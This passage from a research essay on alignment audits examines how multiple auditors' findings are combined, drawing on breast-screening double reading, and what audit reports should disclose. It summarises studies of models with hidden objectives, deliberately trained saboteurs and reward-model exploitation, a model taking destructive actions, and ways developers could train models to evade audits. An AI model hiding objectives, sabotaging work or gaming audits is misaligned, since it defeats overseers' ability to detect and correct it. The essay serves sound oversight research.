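Medical researchers have a milder version of the same problem but still run these studies. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of six readers per study, with fewer than ten in 69% of the studies. VIPER struggled to fill the 100 reader places across its five parts, so it let people take part more than once with different cases, and 42 people were enough. An audit study could reuse auditors in the same way, as long as every target model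 is new to them.

A few auditors can provide most of the benefit. In the invented example with 56 models, the standard error fell from 11.1 points with one auditor to 6.6 with four and 5.5 with eight, so the first three extra auditors accounted for about four fifths of the total improvement. A large developer or a government institute could feasibly use four auditors.

If experts really are that rare, a small study also covers a larger share of them. Suppose only 12 people in the world could do this work and six took part. The study would then cover half the population, which roughly halves the variance that comes from sampling auditors. This argument fails if many new auditors are about to enter the field.

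AI auditors can carry out more audits than people can, but researchers have to check that they are a good substitute. The proposed design tests this by giving both groups the same 24 models. If a tool helps the AI auditors and its effect on the human auditors is in the same direction, the larger AI study becomes more persuasive. If the two groups' results disagree, the AI results should be applied only to audits that AI agents carry out.

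Researchers who can't get weeks of expert time could instead run a shared-output study, in which all the auditors interpret the same evidence. An expert might get through a dozen models in a day or two. The study would leave out differences in how auditors search for evidence, but it would measure how much their interpretations differ. No interpretability audit has yet measured this with a group of human experts.

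## Combining the findings of several auditors

A developer who commissions several auditors still has to make one decision about the target model, and so needs a rule for turning several findings into one. Medicine has four common rules, and each has an obvious equivalent in an audit:

- **Any flag:** the panel reports a problem if at least one auditor reports it.
- **Majority:** the panel reports a problem if more than half of the auditors do.
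- **Arbitration:** two auditors work separately, and a further auditor decides the cases on which they disagree.
- **Consensus:** the auditors discuss each disputed case until they agree.

### Missed problems and false alarms under each rule

Suppose three auditors each flag 60% of misaligned models and 10% of clean ones, and their errors are unrelated. These figures are invented.

| Rule | Misaligned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
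|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 60% | 10% |
| Any flag among three | 94% | 27% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 3% |
| Two auditors, with a third as arbiter | 65% | 3% |

Adding auditors under the any-flag rule can only reduce misses and increase false alarms. A majority vote reduces both here, but it reduces false alarms far more.

Arbitration gives the same results as a majority vote if the arbiter is a third auditor of equal skill, because the third verdict matters only when the first two differ. It also requires fewer audits, since the third auditor is needed for only 48% of the misaligned models and 18% of the clean ones. An arbiter who can read both findings and rerun the prompts behind them might do better than a majority vote, though one who tends to side with the more confident auditor might do worse.

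A majority vote reduces misses only if each auditor finds the problem more than half the time. The AuditBench agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. If three independent auditors each had that success rate, a majority would find the problem in only 29% of cases, while at least one would find it in 73%.

Consensus has no formula, because the result depends on who persuades whom and on what happens if nobody gives way.

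### Double reading in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two readers examine every mammogram, so they are the best source of evidence on these rules. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed 106,093 Dutch screening examinations for two years. Two radiologists read each one, as did two radiographers (the staff who take the images). Because the readers recorded their opinions separately, Duijm and colleagues could work out the results of applying different rules to the same films.

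| Rule | Women referred for tests | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1.24% | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, with discussion | 1.36% | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, any flag | 1.39% | 68.8% |
| Two radiologists, who also review the radiographers' flags | 1.48% | 73.2% |
| One radiologist and the radiographers, any flag | 1.96% | 75.2% |
| Two radiologists and the radiographers, any flag | 2.04% | 76.9% |

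Discussion between the two radiologists made little difference compared with the any-flag rule, probably because a radiologist who was still convinced afterwards could refer the woman anyway. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, so an independent second reading might have helped more.

Reviewing the radiographers' flags had a bigger effect. The radiographers flagged 713 women whom the radiologists had not referred. On review, the radiologists referred 122 of them and found 36 cancers. They dismissed the other 591, 28 of whom had cancer. The any-flag rule would have caught those 28 cancers with 591 more referrals, or about 21 for each extra cancer.

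Under the any-flag rule, a second reader increases both detections and false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 examinations in which the second radiologist could not see the first one's decision. The second reading raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000.

Arbitration can avoid this trade-off. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women for tests, and the two readers together flagged 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled only 4.08%, yet 627 of the 7,055 cancers they detected had been flagged only by the second reader.

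Those extra cancers were smaller and less aggressive on average, so finding them may have helped the women less than the count suggests. The study also can't show how many cancers the arbiters wrongly dismissed, because the 7,055 includes only cancers found through screening.

### Why auditors should record their findings before they confer

Double reading loses some of its value if the second reader follows the first. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared readings of 1,119,191 women in England. Some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time in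 both groups.

This influence matters because cases usually go to arbitration when the readers disagree. If the second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, the woman is sent straight to further tests without an arbiter reviewing her case. Recalls were slightly more likely to reveal cancer when the second reader had not seen the first reader's decision (22.1% compared with 20.6%), but the overall detection rate did not clearly differ.

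The evidence is observational, and some of these differences probably come from the centres. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader could not see the first reader's decisions, and the second reader's behaviour can't explain that difference.

Auditors could influence each other more than radiologists do, since an auditor who reads another's finding learns what to look for. This can be useful, because a colleague's idea may help an auditor confirm something neither would have established alone. Auditors can get this benefit and still produce independent findings if each submits a finding, with its evidence, before seeing anyone else's. They can then confer and revise, as long as the original findings stay on file. Researchers can also use the originals to recalculate the result under other rules for combining findings, though they should choose the main rule in advance.

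### Anthropic's pooled investigator agents

In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the auditing game that its human teams had played. The agents solved it in 13% of single runs. When an outer agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

Single agents often fixated on an early hypothesis for the rest of the run. Parallel runs start from the same state, but chance differences soon lead them to different hypotheses. A bad early hypothesis then wastes one run instead of the whole investigation, and the outer agent can compare the hypotheses without having committed to any of them.

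Pooling may also have helped by bringing together different symptoms of the model's hidden objective. According to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the target model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. In one successful run, the investigator used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. This habit looks like one symptom of the hidden objective. An outer agent with several symptoms from different runs might recognise the pattern, which it could not do by simply counting flags.

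The 42% may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar target, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, though the researchers took measures against overfitting. The game's only target model has a hidden objective, so the game doesn't measure how often the outer agent would combine several weak suspicions about a clean model into a confident false alarm.

### What ten runs can and cannot add

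If ten runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75.$$

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each run has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of ten does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

A stricter rule reduces both figures:

| Rule for ten runs | Hidden behaviour found | Clean model flagged |
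|---|---|---|
| At least one run flags | 75% | 40% |
| At least two runs flag | 38% | 9% |
| At least six runs flag | Less than 0.1% | Almost never |

A majority vote of the ten runs would almost never identify the behaviour, because most runs fail. Requiring two flags is a reasonable compromise, and it works better if both runs must describe the same behaviour, because correct findings all point to one behaviour while false ones may point to many. If false alarms were spread evenly over 20 possible behaviours, two of the ten runs would report the same wrong behaviour only about 0.6% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since language models tend to make the same errors.

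The 75% also assumes that someone can recognise the successful run. Haiku's 16 chat-only runs on one AuditBench model that opposes AI regulation could have produced up to 160 guesses in total, and only one run's list contained the right answer. Anthropic's outer agent faced the same difficulty. About four independent runs would be enough to reach its 42% if the agent always recognised a correct finding. If it pooled ten or more runs, the findings probably often included the answer and the agent failed to pick it out.

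Across several target models, though, runs of one agent tend to fail together on the models it finds hard. Suppose an agent finds the behaviour 71% of the time in half of the target models and never finds it in the rest. Its average success rate is 35.5%, and with $n$ runs per model the share of behaviours that at least one run finds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.29^{n}\right).$$

| Runs per model | All models equally hard | Half the models impossible for this agent | Clean models flagged |
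|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 58% | 46% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | Just under 50% | 40% |

The agent cannot exceed 50%, however many times it is run. The first three runs provide nearly all the benefit, and the next seven add about one percentage point while false alarms nearly triple. False alarms would grow more slowly if the agent kept flagging the same clean models, but nobody has measured whether it does.

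The average success rate is the same in both cases, so a developer needs success counts for each target model to know which one applies. If every run fails on some models, the money is better spent on a different auditor or another tool.

### Breast screening with AI support

Recent screening trials have tested using AI as one of the readers or to decide how many people read each film. The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, assigned 105,915 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how the software in the AI group scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

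*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. False alarms did not increase significantly, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results, which also cover interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds. epocrates' *AI assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*, a summary for doctors, gives the sensitivity as 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and the specificity as 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That difference was not statistically significant, but the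 trial's aim was to show that AI support was no worse.

In the MASAI trial, the software sent second readers where they were most needed and also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. The trial supports the whole procedure, but it can't separate the benefits of these two changes.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI read examinations separately from two radiologists, who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set AI score went to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Every woman had all three readings, so the comparison did not depend on how women were divided into groups.

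Two other studies found higher detection with AI, but neither randomised the women. AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist reads each film, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives rates of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without for PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group.

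The review advises against using its own pooled estimate from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. In MASAI the software mainly assisted the human reader, while in ScreenTrustCAD it served as a separate reader. The same distinction matters in audits, where software may assist a human auditor or act as a separate auditor.

### Panels of people and AI agents

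A mixed panel is most useful if people and AI agents miss different things. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that they do, from the related task of checking benchmarks for faults. Each benchmark task has an instruction, a reference solution and a scoring script, which can contradict one another.

Five language models checked 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had separately revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them exactly, and the five models together identified 20. All five missed the other four issues. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed about one issue, given their individual success rates.

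In one task, all five models caught a problem that the experts had missed. The instruction asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between groups, but the reference program first removed two samples that the instruction never mentioned. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author had a good reason for removing them, which made the omission hard for experts to notice. However, the experts noticed that the term "frequency ratio" was ambiguous in one question, and none of the models did.

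The evidence from a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, is firmer because its developers confirmed 12 faults that had survived several rounds of human review. In one case, the task instructions specified a chemical notation for drugs, but the scoring script checked for their ordinary names.

Pooling five models also meant more work for people. The models produced 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, including duplicates, compared with 66 from Opus alone. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the 272 findings that did not match an expert revision. They judged 24 to be strong candidates, describing five separate problems. The sorting was quick, but checking a suspected behaviour in a target model would usually take longer than checking a mismatch between two files. Several of the researchers also work at Phylo, the company that published the expert revisions.

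In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed panel of a human and an automated agent, which audited AI models through conversations instead of interpretability tools. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the human then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The human classified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs.

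The agent nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost those flags when it combined the results from thousands of transcripts. Averaging is a poor way to detect rare behaviour. If ten of 2,000 hypothetical transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04. The human succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

This test may have been easier than a real audit, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. But all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released one. The test also involved only one person, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

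A person who only reviews the agents' flags can remove false alarms but can't find what the agents missed. Someone on the panel should therefore also search without seeing the agents' output. To continue the invented example, suppose a human auditor finds the behaviour in 30% of target models, and that this rate is the same for models on which the agent always fails. Adding this person to three runs of the agent would raise the share of behaviours found from 49% to 64%, even though the person is worse than the agent on average, while adding seven more runs of the agent instead would raise it by only one point.

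### Whether to resolve a disagreement

The case for resolving disagreements is partly practical. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a panel that leaves every dispute open gives each auditor a veto. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes a British screening unit that discussed 815 women on whom its two readers disagreed. The unit recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers. Recalling all 815 would have meant testing another 503 women whom the discussion had judged healthy.

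In breast screening, women whom two radiologists clear only after discussion are at higher risk than women whom both clear at once. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway, where any suspicion from either radiologist leads to a discussion. Of the cancers that screening detected, 23% had been flagged by only one radiologist. Among the 30,242 women cleared after discussion, 117 had an interval cancer within two years, or 3.9 per 1,000, compared with about 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both radiologists had cleared at once. After adjustment for age and screening history, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for the women cleared after discussion.

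Disagreement is therefore a weak warning sign. More than 99% of the dismissed women had no interval cancer, and 735 of the 911 interval cancers occurred in women whom both radiologists had cleared. The higher rate also does not prove that the discussions went wrong. Some women may have mammograms that are hard to read and also a higher risk of cancer, so a later tumour may not be the one a radiologist suspected.

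The argument for keeping a disagreement open is stronger in audits than in breast screening. Recalling a healthy woman causes anxiety and sometimes a biopsy, whereas retesting a model takes its developer time and money but usually harms nobody. The developer can also repeat the test on the same model, while a woman's breast will have changed by her next mammogram. And when most runs miss a behaviour, as in Anthropic's game, a correct finding would often come from only one run.

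When auditors disagree, the most sensible policy is probably to make the decision but keep investigating the disagreement. An arbiter can judge that a flag from only one auditor is too weak to delay a release and still give that target model top priority for further investigation. The next auditor should preferably use a different method, and should start with the test that would best show which of the first two auditors was right.

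## What an audit report should say about its auditors

An audit report has to describe its auditors as well as the target model. A developer or regulator who is told only that "the auditors found no evidence of deception" cannot know whether six people worked separately for a month or one AI agent ran once. Interpretability has no standard for describing auditors, but guidance from medicine and AI evaluation covers most of what a reader needs.

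### What existing guidance asks for

The most general list comes from medical research, where Kottner, Audigé and colleagues proposed the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists the 15 items. Researchers should state which population of raters they are interested in, how many raters took part and why, what training and experience the raters had, what information they could see, whether they worked independently, and how often they repeated a rating. Researchers should also report agreement with a measure of its uncertainty and, if possible, publish detailed results. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* also suggests defining the reference standard and describing the populations the raters and cases came from.

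GRRAS is for studies that set out to measure agreement, which most audits do not. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a closer case, in which clinicians who read scans help to test a product. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a clinician to check. This non-binding guidance recommends that manufacturers justify the number of readers on statistical and clinical grounds and describe the readers' qualifications, experience and training. It also recommends confidence intervals that account for variation between readers as well as between cases.

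The FDA also says that manufacturers should set the scoring process, which determines whether a reader's answer matches the truth, before the study starts. If people do the scoring, the manufacturer should report how many there were, their qualifications, their instructions and how the study dealt with inconsistencies between them. Clinicians who help to establish the reference standard should not also serve as readers.

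*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for AI evaluations, based on 25 earlier papers and refined through interviews with experts. It covers the auditors' expertise and background, how many there were, how much time they had, what access the developer gave them, who chose and paid them, and whether they had conflicts of interest. It has no question about whether the auditors agreed. The closest question is about how the people who reviewed the evaluation resolved their own disagreements.

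The checklist that van der Ben and colleagues drew up for automated explanations of sparse autoencoder features is the narrowest of the four, with one field for each source of variation that their experiments exposed. Researchers should report:

- the corpus that the example texts came from;
- how many examples they used and how they selected them;
- how many independent draws they made;
- the name and version of the explainer;
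- at least one measure of stability.

Anyone who makes only one draw should acknowledge this as a limitation. The report of an audit with one auditor could likewise state "one auditor, agreement not measured". The checklist omits the scorer, which tests the descriptions, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that changing the scorer can affect the scores. An audit report should include the grader, which is the equivalent of the scorer.

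They also propose a test to run before interpreting any scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, by default the draw of example texts. An intraclass correlation below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable. If the top-ranked features from two draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance, the choice of features is unreliable too. Passing both parts is necessary but does not make the scores valid. A developer who uses an AI auditor could similarly rerun the auditor on fresh samples of the target model's outputs and report how often the finding changed.

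### The items and the reasons for them

The table combines the four sources into a list for audits. The last column shows which sources call for each item, at least in part.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it | Asked for by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and kind of auditors | Six runs of one AI model are one auditor, however often they agree. | GRRAS, FDA, Staufer and colleagues |
| Experience, or model version and full prompt | A finding can depend on the auditor's skill or on what the instructions told it to look for. | All four, though none asks for an AI auditor's full prompt |
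| Prior knowledge | Finding a behaviour is easier for an auditor who knows that there is one. | GRRAS, Staufer and colleagues |
| Independence | Agreement is weaker evidence if one auditor had already seen the other's finding. | GRRAS, FDA |
| Tools and time | Finding nothing in two hours of chat means less than finding nothing in two weeks with full access. | Staufer and colleagues |
| Number of runs, including discarded ones | A behaviour that appears in one run of twenty needs more checking than one that appears in all of them. | GRRAS, van der Ben and colleagues |
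| Matching rule and grader | A loose rule or a lenient grader can make different findings look the same. | FDA |
| Each auditor's finding before discussion | Auditors influence each other once they confer, so later findings overstate their agreement. | GRRAS, as detailed results |
| Agreement, with an interval | A few auditors can all agree by luck. | GRRAS; van der Ben and colleagues, without the interval |
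| Unresolved dissent | The dissenter may have noticed something that the others missed. | None |

Publishing the individual findings also makes the choice of agreement statistic less important, because readers can calculate whichever one they prefer.

Some of these items need more detail when the auditor is an AI agent. The report should include the agent's full prompt, because "look for deception" and "find the strongest evidence of deception" could be summarized the same way but produce different findings. Bertran and colleagues found that their AI data analysts changed their conclusions when their instructions changed, and they want researchers to disclose full prompts the way they would disclose code and data.

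Their study also shows why a report should count discarded runs. Their automated reviewer rejected 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. If an audit report included only the accepted runs, readers would not know that nearly half of one agent's runs had been rejected, and they couldn't check whether the discarded runs had reached a different conclusion.

It is harder to find out what an AI agent already knows than what a person does, because nobody can simply ask the agent what it has read. In pilot runs, some of the AI analysts recalled the published results for the football dataset from their training instead of analysing the data. The report should therefore give the date the agent's training data ends and, for a test set such as AuditBench, the date its behaviours became public.

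A report should say whether its auditors worked separately from each other and whether they are independent of the developer. It should cover both because auditors who work separately may still all hope for another contract from the same company. GRRAS covers whether raters worked separately. Staufer and colleagues discuss independence from the developer and warn about "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion.

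### What current reports disclose

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. Seven gave details of access, computing resources or time. Three covered the auditors' selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, but these mostly described people hired to provide a human baseline rather than the main auditing team.

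On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, 0.75 for the auditors' identity, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and conflicts of interest. The scores measure only disclosure, so a careful evaluation with a brief report could score badly. One interviewee attributed the gaps to lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show an evaluation's quality. Developers also had little outside pressure to disclose more, since only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the survey called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources.

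More recent reports are mainly system cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". In that sentence, Anthropic does not say how many testers there were or whether they reached their view before seeing the company's own.

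Anthropic used similar wording for an earlier model, Mythos 5, which sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic wrote that "our interpretability analyses indicate" the model was aware of crossing a line as it did so. Auditors could easily disagree about such a finding, because someone has to decide whether a pattern of activations amounts to awareness. The sentence leaves out how many people or agents made that judgement and whether any of them disagreed. Summaries have little room for such details, so their absence isn't evidence that Anthropic failed to check.

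Developers sometimes publish how opinions divided. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a later Anthropic system card, quotes the results of a biology exercise with two scenarios. In one, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 said so. The same format would suit an alignment audit, which could report how many auditors saw a behaviour and how many didn't.

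Mowshowitz also describes an outside assessment that seems to conflict with the developer's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk, and Mowshowitz argues that no one can be confident in that decision given METR's estimate. However, the estimate concerned a different internal model, which he describes as reasonably close in capability. This difference may explain part of the conflict, so a report that cites several assessors should name the exact version each examined.

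He also asks what biology results would have crossed the next threshold, after Anthropic decided that the model's results did not. The same criticism applies to audits, and a panel of auditors can avoid it by stating in advance how many of them must report a behaviour before the panel reports it.

The items about AI auditors already matter in commercial practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists AI agents that try to provoke misaligned behaviour as one of the company's three main methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. If two developers both report that their agents found little, a reader needs to know which agents they used and how long each one searched. Ordinary test results already have this problem. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers who report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

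Some research papers on audits already give much of this information. The AuditBench paper gives the auditor model's name, its token limit and the number of runs. The study of Anthropic's deliberately trained saboteurs reports that one person had two hours with the transcripts. Neither study had several human auditors, so neither could report agreement among them, but both show that most of the other items are practical to publish.

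### A specimen for six auditors

This entry describes an invented audit of one target model before its release.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Four people (1 to 4) and two AI agents from different developers (5 and 6) |
| Experience | People: two to seven years in interpretability. Agents: versions listed, prompts in restricted annex |
| Links to developer | One employee |
| Prior knowledge | No earlier findings |
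| Independence | All filed findings before conferring |
| Tools | Chat, sparse autoencoder, activation oracle |
| Time and runs | 30 hours per person; five runs per agent, none discarded |
| Matching rule | Same behaviour and trigger. Two graders, unaware of authorship, agreed on 9 of 10 pairs; a third settled the other |
| First findings | 1, 2, 5 and 6: accepts users' false medical claims (agent 5 in five runs, agent 6 in three). 3: flatters all users. 4: no problem |
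| Agreement | Four of six (67%; 95% interval 30% to 90%) |
| After discussion | 3 joined the majority. 4 dissents, having seen the behaviour only in role play |
| Panel verdict | Problem, by majority rule set in advance |

Without this entry, the developer might learn only that the panel had found a problem with medical claims. Given the dissent, an obvious next test is to make the same false claims outside role play. The first findings show that auditor 3 changed position after hearing from the others, so the final five-to-one count overstates how far the auditors agreed independently.

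The interval is a Wilson interval for the share of similar auditors who would report the behaviour. It assumes that the six auditors are a random sample and that their errors are independent. This is generous, because the two agents may make the same mistakes. The entry gives no kappa because the panel examined only one target model. If the same six auditors had also examined a test set with known answers, the report should add how often each found a planted behaviour and how often each flagged a clean model. Readers would learn more about the auditors from those rates than from their years of experience.

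### Could developers train against the audit?

A developer who knows exactly how auditors search could train a model to pass the search without removing the behaviour. Publishing full prompts, test scenarios and worked examples from the matching rule would make this easier. The number of auditors, their experience, their independence and their level of agreement would not help the developer much. The list of tools would also reveal little, because auditors usually get access to the model's activations from the developer, who therefore knows roughly what they can do.

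The sensible solution is to publish most of the entry and put the sensitive parts in an annex for regulators and other auditors. Staufer and colleagues also recommend redaction, which companies already use to protect commercial information. Outside researchers cannot check a withheld prompt, so the public version should at least state what kind of information is missing and who has seen it.

The FDA faces a similar problem when manufacturers test new software on scans they have used before, because the software may become tuned to those scans. It discourages such reuse but recommends controls for manufacturers who want to attempt it:

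- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that keeps growing;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often anyone can use a case;
- keep the cases away from the people who develop the software, who see only summary results;
- log every use of the data;
- use new readers for each study.

Most of these controls would work for audits. An auditing organisation could keep a growing collection of scenarios, draw some at random for each audit and retire them after a few uses. The hardest control to copy is the separation between testers and developers, because many developers audit their own models. They would need a team whose prompts and transcripts the training staff cannot see. It would also be hard to find new auditors for every audit, because there are few experts.

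The FDA also asks manufacturers to report results separately for reused and new cases. An audit report could do this too. If a model behaves well in scenarios from earlier audits and badly in new ones, its developer may have trained it on the old ones, deliberately or not.

Secrecy alone would not solve the problem. OpenAI notes that models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. Auditors therefore have to keep replacing their scenarios even if they publish nothing, so disclosing retired ones does less harm.

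### Could people misuse published dissent?

A campaigner could quote the one auditor who thought a model dangerous, and a company could quote the one who saw no problem. Auditors who expect this might keep their doubts to themselves, and the published agreement would be higher than the real agreement. In a field this small, a dissenter may also worry about getting future work.

Some of these problems depend on how the report presents the dissent. "Auditor 4 saw the behaviour only in role play" is better than "One auditor disagreed", which invites speculation, because others can test it. The report should give the count, the dissenter's reason and the majority's answer together, so that it is easy to correct anyone who quotes one without the others. It can also say that disagreement is only a weak warning sign, as radiologists' disagreement was for the Norwegian women they cleared after discussion.

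Anonymity can protect the auditors. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising and combining information about auditors' backgrounds. They treated their own interviewees similarly, listing each by role and type of organisation as far as that person allowed. With six auditors, even a short description may identify someone, so the specimen states that one auditor is an employee of the developer but not which one. Readers cannot tell whether the dissenter was the employee, which they might reasonably want to know. A regulator could receive that information privately.

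Leaving out dissent would allow a worse kind of misuse. Bertran and colleagues warn that selective reporting becomes easier when AI agents can produce many defensible analyses with little effort. A developer could commission twenty AI auditors, publish the twelve reports that found nothing and describe the auditors as unanimous. This would be misleading even if each of the twelve reports were accurate. To prevent this, before the audit begins, the developer should record how many auditors it intends to use, and the final report should account for every one of them.
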